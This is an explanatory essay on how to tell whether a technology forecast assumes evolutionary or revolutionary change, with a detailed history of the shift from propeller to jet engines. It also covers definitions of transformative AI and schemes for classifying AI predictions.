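# Evolutionary and revolutionary technological change: how to tell which one a prediction describes

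## What evolutionary and revolutionary change are

Technological change is evolutionary when engineers improve the existing method of doing a task. It is revolutionary when a different method takes over the task, as the jet engine took over from the piston engine and propeller. Forecasters often give a figure and a date without saying which kind of change they assume. The distinction matters because they can check a prediction of evolutionary change against the record of past improvement, but an old method's record may have little bearing on a new method with its own limits and difficulties.

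### Working principles and technology families

Whether a change is evolutionary or revolutionary depends on what counts as the same method. In *The structure of invention* (2007), the economist W. Brian Arthur defines a technology as a means to fulfil a human purpose. He argues that every technology exploits some effect, usually a natural one, and he calls the idea of using that effect for the purpose the technology's principle. For example, the reflection of radio waves off metal is an effect, and using the echo to detect distant aircraft is a principle. Arthur counts a technology as radically novel when it achieves its purpose through a principle new to that purpose. Radar passes this test because it used radio echoes, whereas people in the 1930s could already detect aircraft beyond the horizon by listening for their sound. The laser printer also passes, because it paints an image with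 light, whereas the line printer struck fixed characters onto the page.

A technology family is all the designs that share one working principle, such as propellers driven by piston engines. Evolutionary change improves a technology family while keeping its working principle. Revolutionary change replaces one working principle with another for the same task. Researchers who study patents use a similar unit. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, group artifacts that perform one generic function using one recognisable body of knowledge. A shared body of knowledge is a looser criterion than a shared working principle, but the two will often give the same groups.

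Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, use the example of a company that makes large electric ceiling fans. Better blades or a stronger motor would be incremental innovations. Central air conditioning would be a radical one, because it requires compressors, refrigerants and the technical disciplines associated with them. They place the small portable fan between these. It keeps the blade, motor and control system but arranges them differently, so that, for instance, the performance of the blade and the weight of the housing affect each other in new ways. Henderson and Clark call this architectural innovation. The portable fan is an evolutionary change when judged by its working principle, since a motor still turns a blade that pushes air, even if its maker has a lot to relearn.

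Some cases are hard to classify. Arthur accepts that people can dispute whether a principle is new to a purpose, and Henderson and Clark treat their categories as matters of degree. Forecasters do better to record their doubt about such cases than to force a label on them.

### The S-curve

Performance within one technology family often follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the family nears a limit. This is partly because of how engineers spend their effort. Henderson and Clark describe how early car makers tried petrol, electric and steam engines, and both steering wheels and tillers. Once the petrol car had become the accepted design, engineers stopped reconsidering the engine type and refined the parts instead. Such concentrated effort brings quick gains until the easy ones run out. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive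 Technologies* (2010), a study for American government users, warns that a single S-curve is an oversimplification and that most technologies go through a series of them.

A series of S-curves can add up to a trend that looks smooth. The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function, in which performance in year t equals L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))). L is the limit, m is the year when performance reaches half the limit, and k sets how steep the climb is. For example, three imaginary families could have limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 and reach half of those limits in years 0, 10 and 20, each with k = 0.5.

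| Year | Family A | Family B | Family C | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7 | under 1 | 50 |
| 5 | 92 | 76 | 6 | 92 |
| 10 | 99 | 500 | 67 | 500 |
| 15 | 100 | 924 | 759 | 924 |
| 20 | 100 | 993 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Someone who reads only the last column, once a decade, sees performance multiply by ten each time and cannot tell that the working principle changed twice. At five-year intervals the growth is less even, but the best available performance stays within a factor of two of a steady exponential. Family B is still worse than family A in year 5, shortly before overtaking it, so the change of principle appears as faster growth rather than a sudden jump.

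Suppose two forecasters in year 5 predict the best available performance in year 20. One studies family A, correctly sees that it is close to its limit, and predicts about 100. The other extends the ten-year trend in the best available performance and predicts close to 5,000. The second forecaster is right, but the forecast depends on two changes of principle that it does not include. A smooth overall trend is therefore poor evidence that the present family will continue it.

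### Paradigms and skills

The economist Giovanni Dosi gave the distinction its best-known theoretical form in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), borrowing the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn's account of science. A technological paradigm is a shared model of which problems are worth solving and how to solve them. For makers of microprocessors, these problems include raising computing capacity and shrinking dimensions. A trajectory is the path of step-by-step improvement that engineers follow inside the paradigm. In Park and Magee's summary of the theory, a new paradigm makes the knowledge behind the old one less useful or even useless. Dosi wanted an account in which technical and economic forces interact, and he argued against simpler ones in which either market demand or science drives technology. His theory gives a reason to expect evolutionary change to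 be more predictable than revolutionary change, since engineers on a trajectory agree on what to improve next and lose that agreement when the paradigm ends.

Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson, in *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments* (1986), looked at the same events from the firm's point of view. By their definition, quoted in Rothaermel and Hill's *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (2005), a technological discontinuity is an advance so great that no gain in scale, efficiency or design can keep older technologies competitive. It is competence-destroying if making the product now takes new skills and knowledge, and competence-enhancing if it builds on what firms in the industry already know. Tushman and Anderson tested the idea on airlines, cement makers and minicomputer makers. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, the data supported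 their basic hypotheses, including that competence-destroying advances bring more new firms into an industry. These two categories don't correspond exactly to evolutionary and revolutionary change. A new working principle will usually demand new skills, but an advance that enhances existing skills can still be large enough to make the older product uncompetitive.

### Three separate questions

Words like "breakthrough" and "disruptive" run together three questions that a forecaster needs to keep apart:

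- Is the working principle new?
- Does the measured performance jump off its trend?
- Are the effects on society large?

The test of principle already described answers the first question. For the second, the research group AI Impacts offers a measure. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and expresses its size as the number of years by which the progress came early. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate at 10 to 100 years and large above that. This definition is narrower than Tushman and Anderson's because it covers only the measured trend, not what happens to competing products. The size of a discontinuity depends on which trend the forecaster takes as normal. The *Great Eastern*, an outsized Victorian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend fitted to the size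 of British warships, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

A rate change is a lasting change in the slope of a trend, whether or not it starts with a discontinuity. According to AI Impacts, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43 after the printing press reached Western Europe.

The three questions can have different answers for the same technology. Transatlantic telephone and data cables adopted a new principle when they went from copper, which carries electrical signals, to optical fibre, which carries light. But AI Impacts found that total bandwidth across the Atlantic never jumped more than ten years ahead of its earlier trend between 1956 and 2018. The Burj Khalifa in Dubai works on the same principle as earlier skyscrapers, but it stood about 90 years ahead of the trend in building height. It probably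 didn't change how most people live.

A technology can have a large economic effect without using a new principle. Arthur classes James Watt's steam engine as an improvement on Thomas Newcomen's earlier engine, because Watt added a separate condenser but kept the base principle. Arthur takes the case as proof that improvements can matter more economically than pure inventions. The National Research Council similarly thinks that disruption need not involve novel engineering, since many technologies become disruptive merely by crossing a threshold of price or performance. Small technical changes can also do serious harm to particular firms. In the mid-1970s, Xerox's rivals brought out smaller, more reliable copiers that used little new science. Henderson and Clark record that Xerox took almost eight years to produce a competitive machine and lost half its market share in that time.

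Sometimes all three answers are yes. Nuclear weapons, for example, rested on a new principle, and AI Impacts estimates that the jump in energy released per weight of explosive equaled roughly 7,000 years of earlier progress. Such cases are memorable, which is probably why people expect the three to go together.

Researchers disagree about how often performance jumps. Park and Magee maintain that no known results demonstrate statistically reliable discontinuities in performance, and they suspect that many apparent jumps are gaps in the data for fields that were already improving fast. AI Impacts did find jumps, but it looked where it thought they were likely and judged by eye which ones clearly broke the trend. It also included records set by single objects, whereas Park and Magee rely on long-run studies of whole technological domains. Neither body of work justifies inferring a jump in performance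 from a new principle alone.

### Choosing the level

Whether a change counts as evolutionary also depends on where one draws the boundary of the family. Arthur points out that the parts of a technology are themselves technologies, each with its own purpose and principle, in a hierarchy that can be five or six layers deep. A new principle in one layer may leave the layer above it unchanged.

The jet engine, for example, was revolutionary for engine makers. Cattani (2024), in *Resource reallocation across successive systemic innovations*, follows Rolls-Royce through the three innovations that marked civil aviation's move from piston engines to jets: the turbojet, the turboprop and the turbofan. The change was milder for airlines, which went on selling seats on winged aircraft that flew between airports, though the aircraft became faster and larger. Tushman and Anderson studied airlines as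 operators, and according to AcaWiki their sample contained no competence-destroying innovation for that industry, although it had moved from piston engines to jets. A smaller example is the giant magneto-resistance sensor, a component that reads data from computer disks, which Park and Magee treat as a well-known breakthrough within magnetic storage. The principle changed for sensor makers, but the disk as a whole still stored data magnetically.

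Both descriptions of the jet engine are true, so a forecaster should classify the change at the level of the thing the prediction measures. Thrust per kilogram is a property of an engine, so for a prediction about thrust per kilogram, a switch from pistons to jets is revolutionary. The cost of carrying a passenger one mile is a property of an air service, so for a prediction about that cost, the same switch is evolutionary, because it improves an existing kind of transport, winged passenger aircraft.

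Changing levels halfway through an argument can easily make any forecast look safe or any advance look dramatic, and the rule prevents this. The lower levels still matter. A steady fall in the cost of air travel may need a revolution in engines to continue, just as the last column of the table above needed families B and C. When a component is close to its limit, a forecaster should classify the prediction at the prediction's own level and separately note which component has to change.

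### Transformative AI

The standard definition of transformative AI settles only the third question, about effects. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it roughly as AI that sets off a change in civilisation at least as great as the one farming or industrialisation brought about. LessWrong's entry on *Transformative AI* contrasts the term with "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence", which refer to what a system can do.

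The comparison with the industrial revolution is hard to apply. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what it would mean for a given advance in AI to cause change on that scale. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, concedes that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. Karnofsky had tried to make it more precise with a longer version, which a system satisfies if it fits any one of three descriptions. It could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing some other technology that then drives a transition on that scale. It could perform, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. Or it could itself be the main driver of the transition, for instance as a technology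 of surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The longer version mentions abilities and costs, but it doesn't specify a working principle or require performance to leave its trend. Karnofsky meant it to be inclusive, and stressed that there are many possible paths, some of which would not require machines to reproduce most of what human brains do. A larger version of today's language models, the programs behind chatbots, would qualify if it could do most paid work at the stated cost, and so would a system built on a principle that nobody has yet found. Under the first of the three descriptions, the revolutionary change might lie outside AI. AI could improve along its existing trend until it could do the work of scientists, and then invent something that works on a new principle.

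## How aircraft went from propellers to jets

Until the 1940s almost every powered aircraft used a piston engine to turn a propeller. The propeller pushes a wide column of air backwards slightly faster than the aircraft is flying, and the reaction pushes the aircraft forwards. A turbojet also works by reaction, but with a smaller, much faster stream. Air enters at the front, a compressor squeezes it, fuel burns in it continuously, and the hot gas turns a turbine. The turbine takes enough energy from the gas to drive the compressor, and the remaining energy drives the gas out of the back as a jet.

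Historians disagree about what people in the 1930s had reason to expect, and speed records rose more smoothly than the word "revolution" suggests.

### The limits of the propeller

A propeller blade is a small wing that moves in a circle, and its tip moves fastest. If a propeller is 3.3 metres across and turns 1,400 times a minute, rotation alone moves its tip at π × 3.3 × 1,400 / 60, or about 242 metres per second. The tip also moves forwards with the aircraft, at right angles to the rotation, so the two speeds combine by Pythagoras's theorem. At a flight speed of 200 metres per second (about 450 mph), the tip moves through the air at √(242² + 200²), or about 314 metres per second.

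Sound travels at about 340 metres per second near the ground but only about 300 in the cold air high up. At that height, the tip of this propeller reaches the speed of sound when the aircraft is flying at about 400 mph, and it is supersonic by the time the aircraft reaches two thirds of the speed of sound.

At low speeds, designers could treat air as incompressible, like water. *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a history of jet research at the American government's Langley aeronautical laboratory, describes how this no longer worked by 1939. Near the speed of sound, drag rose sharply and lift fell, especially on wings and propellers. A propeller blade near that speed absorbs more of the engine's power and produces less thrust. Turning the propeller more slowly helps up to a point. But when the aircraft flies at 250 metres per second, the propeller can turn no faster than about 960 times a minute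 if its tips are to stay below 300 metres per second. Each turn must then absorb nearly 50% more energy to use the same engine power.

Power was a second problem. Drag grows roughly with the square of speed, and the power needed to overcome it is drag multiplied by speed, so the power needed grows roughly with the cube of speed. Meher-Homji, in *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery*, records that aircraft piston engines went from under 350 horsepower in 1925 to over 3,500 in 1945. All else equal, ten times the power makes an aircraft only about 2.15 times as fast (the cube root of 10). Piston engines were quickly becoming more powerful, but each additional horsepower added less speed than the one before.

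### Why early jets wasted fuel at low speed

A jet has the opposite weakness. Propulsive efficiency is the share of the energy given to the air that does useful work in moving the aircraft. Suppose a mass m of air enters the engine each second at the flight speed V and leaves at the jet speed J. The thrust is m(J − V), and the useful power is the thrust multiplied by V. The energy added to the air each second is ½m(J² − V²). Dividing the useful power by the energy added gives the ideal propulsive efficiency:

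2 / (1 + J/V)

The formula ignores the small mass of the fuel. It gives 100 per cent efficiency only when the jet leaves at the flight speed, and then there is no thrust. The most efficient engine for a given thrust therefore moves a lot of air and speeds it up only a little, as a propeller does. A jet that leaves at many times the flight speed carries most of its energy off behind the aircraft.

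| Flight speed | Propeller stream 20% faster than the aircraft | Jet at 460 m/s | Jet at 1,609 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mph | 91% | 18% | 5% |
| 250 mph | 91% | 39% | 13% |
| 500 mph | 91% | 65% | 24% |

The propeller column leaves out drag on the blades, which makes propellers very inefficient at high speed. The two jet speeds come from real proposals. The slower one is based on the work of Frank Whittle, a British air force officer who patented a turbojet in 1930. Whittle (1945) gave the design figures for his first experimental engine: 26 pounds of air and about a third of a pound of fuel each second, for 1,240 pounds of thrust at standstill. These figures imply a jet speed of about 460 metres per second. The faster jet, at a mile a second, comes from Buckingham's *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes* (1923), which considered the proposal for the American government and rejected it.

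### Constant's presumptive anomaly

The historian Edward Constant gave the best-known explanation of the jet's origins in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). He argued that the jet's inventors responded to a presumptive anomaly, which is a scientific reason to expect that a working technology will fail under future conditions or that a different one will do much better. The piston engine and propeller still met pilots' needs. But according to the summary of Constant's theory in *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons* (Budrass, 2018), research had suggested by 1930 that both the propeller and the ordinary wing would lose efficiency steeply at high speed. A turbojet would gain efficiency, because its forward motion would help compress the incoming air. Constant could then explain why only a handful of men created the turbojet: they knew aerodynamics and worked outside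 the established engine industry.

The dates fit this account. Whittle began thinking about a gas turbine for aircraft in about 1928 and tried unsuccessfully to interest firms in 1930. He ran an engine on the bench in 1937, and one of his engines first powered an aircraft in flight in May 1941. Hans von Ohain, a physicist at Göttingen, independently arrived at a similar design and persuaded the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel to pay for it. His engine powered the first turbojet flight in August 1939. Piston engines kept gaining power throughout these years.

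Virginia Dawson disputes this motive in *Engines and Innovation*, a history of an American engine laboratory that NASA (2023) has put online. She finds little evidence that trouble at the propeller tips influenced either man, and thinks the jet's simplicity attracted them. Designers had added more cylinders to piston engines for power, then superchargers to force in enough of the thin air at altitude, then intercoolers to remove the extra heat. A turbojet could replace all this with one rotating assembly. Meher-Homji agrees with Constant that both men clearly saw the need to replace the propeller for high-speed flight.

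The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a presumptive anomaly can concern the new technology as well as the old one. Whittle gave reasons for expecting a turbine to work better in the air than on the ground. Cold air at high altitude would make the engine more efficient, and the aircraft's forward speed would provide some of the compression. The turbine would also need to take only part of the energy in the gas, leaving the rest for thrust. These are scientific arguments that a different technology would do much better under future conditions, whether or not Whittle was also worried about propellers.

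For a forecaster, the inventors' private motives matter less than what other people could have known. In 1935 leading aerodynamicists met at the Volta Congress in Rome and seriously discussed flight at and above the speed of sound. Von Ohain later remarked that this should have frightened the engine makers, who paid no attention. Budrass reports that by March 1938 the aircraft designer Willy Messerschmitt, a major customer for engines, had told the German Air Ministry he had no use for a planned 24-cylinder engine of 2,350 horsepower. He cited the rising drag on ordinary wings near the speed of sound, the falling efficiency of the propeller, and the weight of the engine.

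### What misled the doubters

Buckingham, a physicist at the US Bureau of Standards, made a careful calculation. He found that at 250 mph, the highest flying speed then expected, a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as an engine and propeller giving the same useful power. He also expected the machinery to be heavier and more complicated. He saw no prospect that jet propulsion "of the sort here considered" would ever be of practical value, even to the military.

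The words "of the sort here considered" limit his verdict to the scheme he analysed, which had no turbine. A piston engine drove a piston compressor, so the jet needed all the machinery of an ordinary engine and more. *Exploring Unknown Technology* instead says he assumed huge, heavy turbines like those in industry, and it quotes his verdict with an ellipsis in place of the qualification. According to the same history, Langley's researchers accepted his conclusion through the 1920s and early 1930s and did little work on jets as a result.

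Buckingham also assumed one pound of fuel for every 15 pounds of air, which made the jet very hot and fast. He considered using more air, but judged that the loss in producing the jet would outweigh the gain from slowing it down. Whittle's design used about 71 pounds of air for each pound of fuel. Buckingham's figures imply roughly 1.9 pounds of fuel an hour for each pound of thrust at standstill, whereas Whittle's imply about 1.1.

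The assumption about flight speed did at least as much damage. Buckingham's tables show the jet's disadvantage shrinking as the aircraft goes faster, from about five times the propeller's fuel consumption at 200 mph to about three times at 350. Even this comparison leaves out the efficiency that propellers lose at higher speeds, because he assumed that the propeller would stay 70 per cent efficient at every speed. He also assumed sea-level air pressure. Whittle's prospective backers later asked the engineer M. L. Bramson for an independent opinion. Bramson (1935), in *Report on the Whittle System of Aircraft Propulsion (Theoretical Stage)*, instead considered flight at 500 mph and 69,000 feet, and supported Whittle's proposal.

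Anyone could have updated the flight speed in Buckingham's argument against jets without inventing anything. Airspeed records rose by roughly 13 to 16 mph a year over the following decades, a pace that leads from 250 mph in 1922 to 500 mph around 1940. An evolutionary forecast of aircraft speed therefore also predicted, in effect, when the argument against a revolutionary engine would stop holding. In January 1939 the Langley aerodynamicist Eastman Jacobs ordered a fresh look at Buckingham's problem at about 500 mph, and by April 1940 he and his colleagues agreed that jets now deserved experiments.

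People who did consider turbines made another mistake by treating the performance of existing turbines as fixed. In the late 1920s a naval officer, Sidney Vaughn, proposed a gas-turbine jet to the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the agency that ran Langley. Carlton Kemper, an engine specialist there, called it impracticable because of the turbine's "present low efficiency" and excessive weight. In Britain, Whittle, who expected large improvements, complained that people took the usual low figures for turbines and compressors as inevitable.

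Small improvements in the compressor and turbine have a large effect on a gas turbine engine, because the compressor uses most of the energy the turbine produces. In an imaginary engine, a perfect compressor would need 100 units of energy and a perfect turbine would deliver 250. If both are 60 per cent efficient, the compressor needs 167 units and the turbine delivers 150, so the engine cannot keep itself running. At 65 per cent there are about 9 units left over, and at 80 per cent there are 75. Meher-Homji states that Whittle had to raise compressor efficiency from 65 to 80 per cent, and the ratio by which the compressor raised the pressure from 2.5 to 4. He also needed to burn fuel ten times as intensely as the boilers of the day. An expert who extrapolated from power-station turbines could therefore be wrong about a machine that was only moderately better, even if they understood every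 existing one correctly.

Roy Fedden, an engineer at the Bristol Aeroplane Company, made the most explicit evolutionary forecast. In 1933 he wrote that the next decade's aircraft engines would be advanced but not radical, and that any radically different engine would probably appear in cars first. Dawson calls this wide of the mark. Fedden was certainly wrong about cars, since the turbojet's advantages depend on flight, but his forecast for the decade was more accurate than she allows. Jets did not enter service until 1944, and almost all the aircraft that fought in the first four years of the war had piston engines. An evolutionary forecast can be roughly correct for its period and still be a poor guide to what to build next.

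The NACA designed its new engine laboratory in Cleveland around piston engines. When the laboratory's Altitude Wind Tunnel was ready in February 1944, the first engine tested there was a turbojet. By the end of the war, according to the NASA history, most of the carefully planned facilities were obsolete.

Historians explain the American delay in two ways. Negrel (1989), in *Missed Opportunities*, blames the NACA's committee structure and its strategy of getting the most out of existing technology. *Exploring Unknown Technology* puts more weight on secrecy, since the army knew about Whittle's engine in 1941 but did not tell Langley until 1943. Meanwhile, Langley worked on a hybrid in which a piston engine drove a fan inside a duct. Secrecy explains why that project went on for so long, but not the lack of interest in jets in the 1920s and 1930s, when there was nothing yet to keep secret.

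### Factories and lone inventors

In *Making Jet Engines in World War II* (2016), Hermione Giffard objects to telling this history as a story about ideas, as this section has so far, and starts from production instead. She argues that Germany built more jet engines than any other country largely because they could replace more expensive piston engines. In her account, jet engines were cheap substitutes for a country that was short of materials and skilled labour and had failed to develop faster piston-engined aircraft.

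Russell's review of *Making Jet Engines in World War II* gives some of the book's figures. The main German turbojet, the Jumo 004, took about 700 hours to make, against 3,000 for a piston engine, although the makers of some BMW piston engines got that down to 1,250 by the end of the war. The Jumo needed an overhaul after 25 hours of running, and the British Welland after 150. About a third of the German engines never entered service because of poor quality.

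Giffard also credits established manufacturers such as Rolls-Royce, rather than Whittle's small company, with turning the jet into a dependable product. Outsiders supplied the first working designs, but they needed firms that knew how to manufacture engines in quantity, which weakens the familiar claim that outsiders make revolutions. Whittle and von Ohain were also not the only people with the idea. *The Northrop Turbodyne (XT37)* (McCutcheon, 2023) identifies three home-grown American gas-turbine concepts from about the same time. If several groups reach an idea independently within a few years, its arrival probably depends less on any one person than accounts of heroic inventors suggest.

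Budrass rejects much of Giffard's argument about Germany. He notes that in February 1939, before any jet had flown, the German Air Ministry was already planning to spend about 25 million marks on rocket engines and turbojets in 1940 and 1941. At the exchange rate of the time, that was more than Whittle's company received from the British government up to the end of 1943. He also denies that Germany chose jets to save fuel, because the air force gave up some of its capacity to make aviation petrol in order to supply them with diesel. As for the short life of the Jumo, a German investigation in 1942 found that a Messerschmitt 109 on the Eastern Front lasted only 65 hours on average before the air force lost it or wrote it off. An engine that needed replacing every 25 hours was tolerable under those conditions. Giffard published a reply in the same year, titled *What is technical success?*

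Budrass and Giffard disagree largely about the standard for judging the Jumo 004, which was a bad engine for a peacetime airline but may have been a good one for Germany in 1944. Both agree that Germany built thousands of them. Budrass puts German wartime production at almost 6,500 turbojets, compared with about 745 in Britain. If Giffard is even partly right, the theory of high-speed flight explains why engineers started work on the jet better than it explains why a government ordered it in quantity. A forecaster who watched only the speed of aircraft would have missed that jet engines already took less labour to make than piston engines.

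The turbojet also drew on piston-engine technology. Piston engines already used centrifugal compressors, which throw air outwards from a spinning wheel, as superchargers, so both Whittle and von Ohain began with that type. When the head of the US Army Air Forces wanted an American copy of Whittle's engine, he gave the job to General Electric's supercharger division. Dawson concludes that the turbojet was a less radical break than the word "revolution" implies. That is true of its parts, but they worked together in a way that was new to aircraft.

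### What the speed records show

If the jet had produced a sudden leap in performance, it should appear in the official speed records. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020) covers the records from 1903 to 1976 and treats the trend as linear, with the same number of miles per hour added each year. It reports only one discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. This was a 19-year jump in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, took the record. The record had been rising by an average of 16 mph a year, so the jump was about 300 mph. From then until 1965 it rose by an average of 129 mph a year, eight times as fast.

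The Fairey Delta 2 was a jet, and jets had already held the speed record for a decade, so its jump took place within the new technology family. The change from propellers to jets came between two earlier records. The usual lists give about 469 mph for a piston-engined Messerschmitt in April 1939 and about 606 mph for a Gloster Meteor, a British jet fighter, in November 1945.

The Meteor's record, the first by a jet, was 137 mph faster than the 1939 record set about six and a half years earlier, a gain of 21 mph a year. At the trend rate of 16 mph a year, the record would have reached about 574 mph by then, so the Meteor was 32 mph, or two years of progress, above the trend. A forecaster in 1939 would have used a lower rate because they did not know the later records. The record had risen by an average of about 13 mph a year from roughly zero in 1903, and at that rate the Meteor came about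 four years early. By either calculation, the first jet record is well short of a ten-year discontinuity.

The data have several weaknesses. AI Impacts took the records from a Wikipedia list and did not verify them. It used only official records, and it understood the list to cover only crewed aircraft that could take off under their own power. That excludes the rocket aircraft that first broke the sound barrier in 1947, because a bomber carried it into the air.

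The war is a bigger worry because nobody set an official record between 1939 and 1945, when the fastest aircraft were military secrets, so a sudden jump in those years could look like steady progress. If the whole 137 mph increase between the 1939 and 1945 records had come in a single flight just after the first, it would have equaled 8.6 years of progress at 16 mph a year, or 10.5 years at 13 mph a year. Unless an unrecorded jet was much faster than the Meteor, the largest discontinuity that could be missing from the records is therefore right at the ten-year threshold.

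Aircraft speed records fit the pattern of overlapping S-curves. The first jets were not much faster than the best propeller aircraft, which had been improving for 40 years. The main effect of jets came about a decade later, when the records began to rise faster. New engines alone probably did not cause this, since supersonic flight also required new wings and a great deal of testing. But propeller aircraft could not have kept up that pace. Someone who expected a revolution to appear as a sudden jump in the speed record would have seen nothing unusual in 1945, and would have noticed the jump of 1956 long after the revolution in engines was over.

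### From turbojet to turbofan

After the war, engineers improved the jet engine, including its compressor, much as they had improved the piston engine. A centrifugal compressor could raise the pressure about fourfold, at an efficiency below 85 per cent. In an axial compressor, air flows straight through alternating rows of moving and fixed blades. Designers could add rows without making the engine wider, and efficiency could approach 90 per cent. Whittle and von Ohain had both expected to move to axial compressors eventually, but started with centrifugal ones because they were easier to build.

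The other main improvement, the turbofan, addressed the low propulsive efficiency that had worried Buckingham. A turbofan uses some of the turbine's power to turn a large fan, which pushes extra air around the engine's hot core, so more air leaves at a lower average speed. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second with a jet speed of 600 has an ideal propulsive efficiency of 59 per cent. If the average jet speed falls to 350, the efficiency rises to 83 per cent. The engine then has to move three and a half times as much air for the same thrust, because it speeds up each kilogram by 100 metres per second instead of 350. The larger fan this requires adds weight and drag, which limits how far designers can lower the jet speed.

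Whittle had patented the turbofan by 1937. It took more than 20 years to become standard, partly because a good fan needed blades that could work with air moving near or above the speed of sound. The NACA's laboratories did much of the research on such blades during the 1950s. Turbofans displaced plain turbojets on airliners in the early 1960s, and they have grown shorter and wider since. Successive improvements made jet engines much lighter for their thrust. The Ghost turbojet powered the first Comet airliners, and the JT9D turbofan powered the first Boeing 747. A Ghost scaled up to match the JT9D's take-off thrust would weigh about four and a half times as much as the JT9D.

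The turbofan is an evolutionary change if the working principle is the gas turbine, since it still compresses air, burns fuel in it continuously and takes power from the hot gas. Some doubt is reasonable, because most of a modern turbofan's thrust comes from the fan, which is close to being a propeller in a duct. In that respect, engineers returned to the propeller's method of accelerating a lot of air by a small amount, with a new source of power and a casing that lets the fan work at higher speeds.

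The propeller's speed limit also rose. By the late 1990s engineers had designed propellers with many swept-back blades that stayed efficient up to about 80 per cent of the speed of sound, roughly the cruising speed of an airliner. No manufacturer had put one into production, because at the fuel prices of the time the savings would not have covered the cost of development.

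## Writing a prediction down so that it can be classified

The first step in classifying a prediction is to rewrite it as five entries:

- the measure, which is the quantity or test that will decide whether the prediction came true
- the level that the measure has to reach
- the date by which it has to get there
- the conditions that the forecaster takes for granted
- the mechanism, or how the technology is supposed to reach the level

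Suppose someone in 1935 had predicted that better piston engines and propellers would raise the official airspeed record to 600 mph by the end of 1945, provided that governments kept paying for fast aircraft. The record did pass 600 mph in November 1945, but the Meteor that set it was a jet, so the prediction would have been right about everything except the mechanism. Anyone who had written down only the speed and the date would have counted it as a successful forecast of evolutionary change.

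### What a missing entry prevents

A prediction needs a measure, because without one nobody can look up the past trend or decide whether the prediction concerns a component or a whole system. The measure also has to be specific. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) points out that the state of the art in machine vision depends on whether the program runs on an ordinary consumer computer or on the world's largest cluster. He also reports objections to "human-level AI" as a measure, including that AI already far exceeds people in some areas.

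A prediction that aircraft will become "much faster" could mean an increase of 10 mph or 1,000 mph unless it states a speed. If it gives no date, nobody can work out how much progress is needed each year, and the prediction can never fail because there is always more time.

If a prediction leaves out the conditions it assumes, a reader cannot tell whether it failed because the reasoning was bad or because circumstances changed. For example, readers who ignored Buckingham's conditions about flight speed and machinery took him to be rejecting jets in general.

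If a prediction gives no mechanism, a forecaster can still compare it with a trend but cannot classify it as evolutionary or revolutionary. The forecaster should leave the classification blank rather than guess.

### Armstrong and Sotala's scheme

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, sort predictions about AI into four types. By AI they mean a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a human's. They count anything that narrows what one expects of the future as a prediction, so a prediction need not contain a date. One of their examples mentions the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which.

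| Type | Example from Armstrong and Sotala | What the example lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline or outcome | An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000 | Mechanism |
| Scenario | A human-level AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run will cause mass unemployment | Date and mechanism |
| Plan | Engineers can build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer | Date |
| Issue or metastatement (a claim about the whole field) | Nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge | Date |

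They also list six methods of arriving at a prediction. A causal model predicts the result from its causes, as in physics. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it. Their example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The outside view groups the new case with older ones and assumes it will follow the same pattern. Someone might notice that many quantities in computing have grown exponentially and conclude that AI will too. The other methods are philosophical argument, the authority of experts, and the authority of non-experts, who include experts speaking outside their field.

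A prediction's method is easily confused with its mechanism. The method is how the forecaster reached the conclusion, and the mechanism is how the technology will reach the predicted level. A forecaster can extend a trend in computer performance without any view on what will keep it going. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a follow-up paper by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), describes an expert who says that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain power and uses Moore's law to find the year. The date comes from the trend, but the claim that this much power is enough rests only on the expert's judgement.

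Many predictions have to be restated before anyone can check them. Armstrong and Sotala recommend extracting the most reasonable claim that evidence could contradict, even if the predictor would not have put it that way. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement equivalent to "no proof of this statement exists in this system". That conclusion is hard to test, so Armstrong and Sotala replace it with a weaker one, that self-reference will cause problems that programmers of advanced AI have to deal with. They warn against using this step to weaken arguments one likes or exaggerate arguments one dislikes.

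The extracted claim often rules out less than the original seemed to. Bruce Edmonds showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This result allows for a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human would ever meet, even though it sounds like a proof that AI is impossible.

The last part of the scheme is a search for hidden assumptions. Lucas had to assume that a real program resembles an ideal system of logic more than it resembles a person, who can hold inconsistent beliefs and still reason. Trends are harder to examine because they come without stated reasons. Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently in some way the model ignores, and asking whether the model would still have worked. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, predicted the next great economic transformation from the dates of earlier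 ones, including farming and industry. Armstrong and colleagues object that the industrial revolution could plausibly have come later if Europe had lacked large coal reserves. Moore's law did better in their test and seemed to need little more than a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes.

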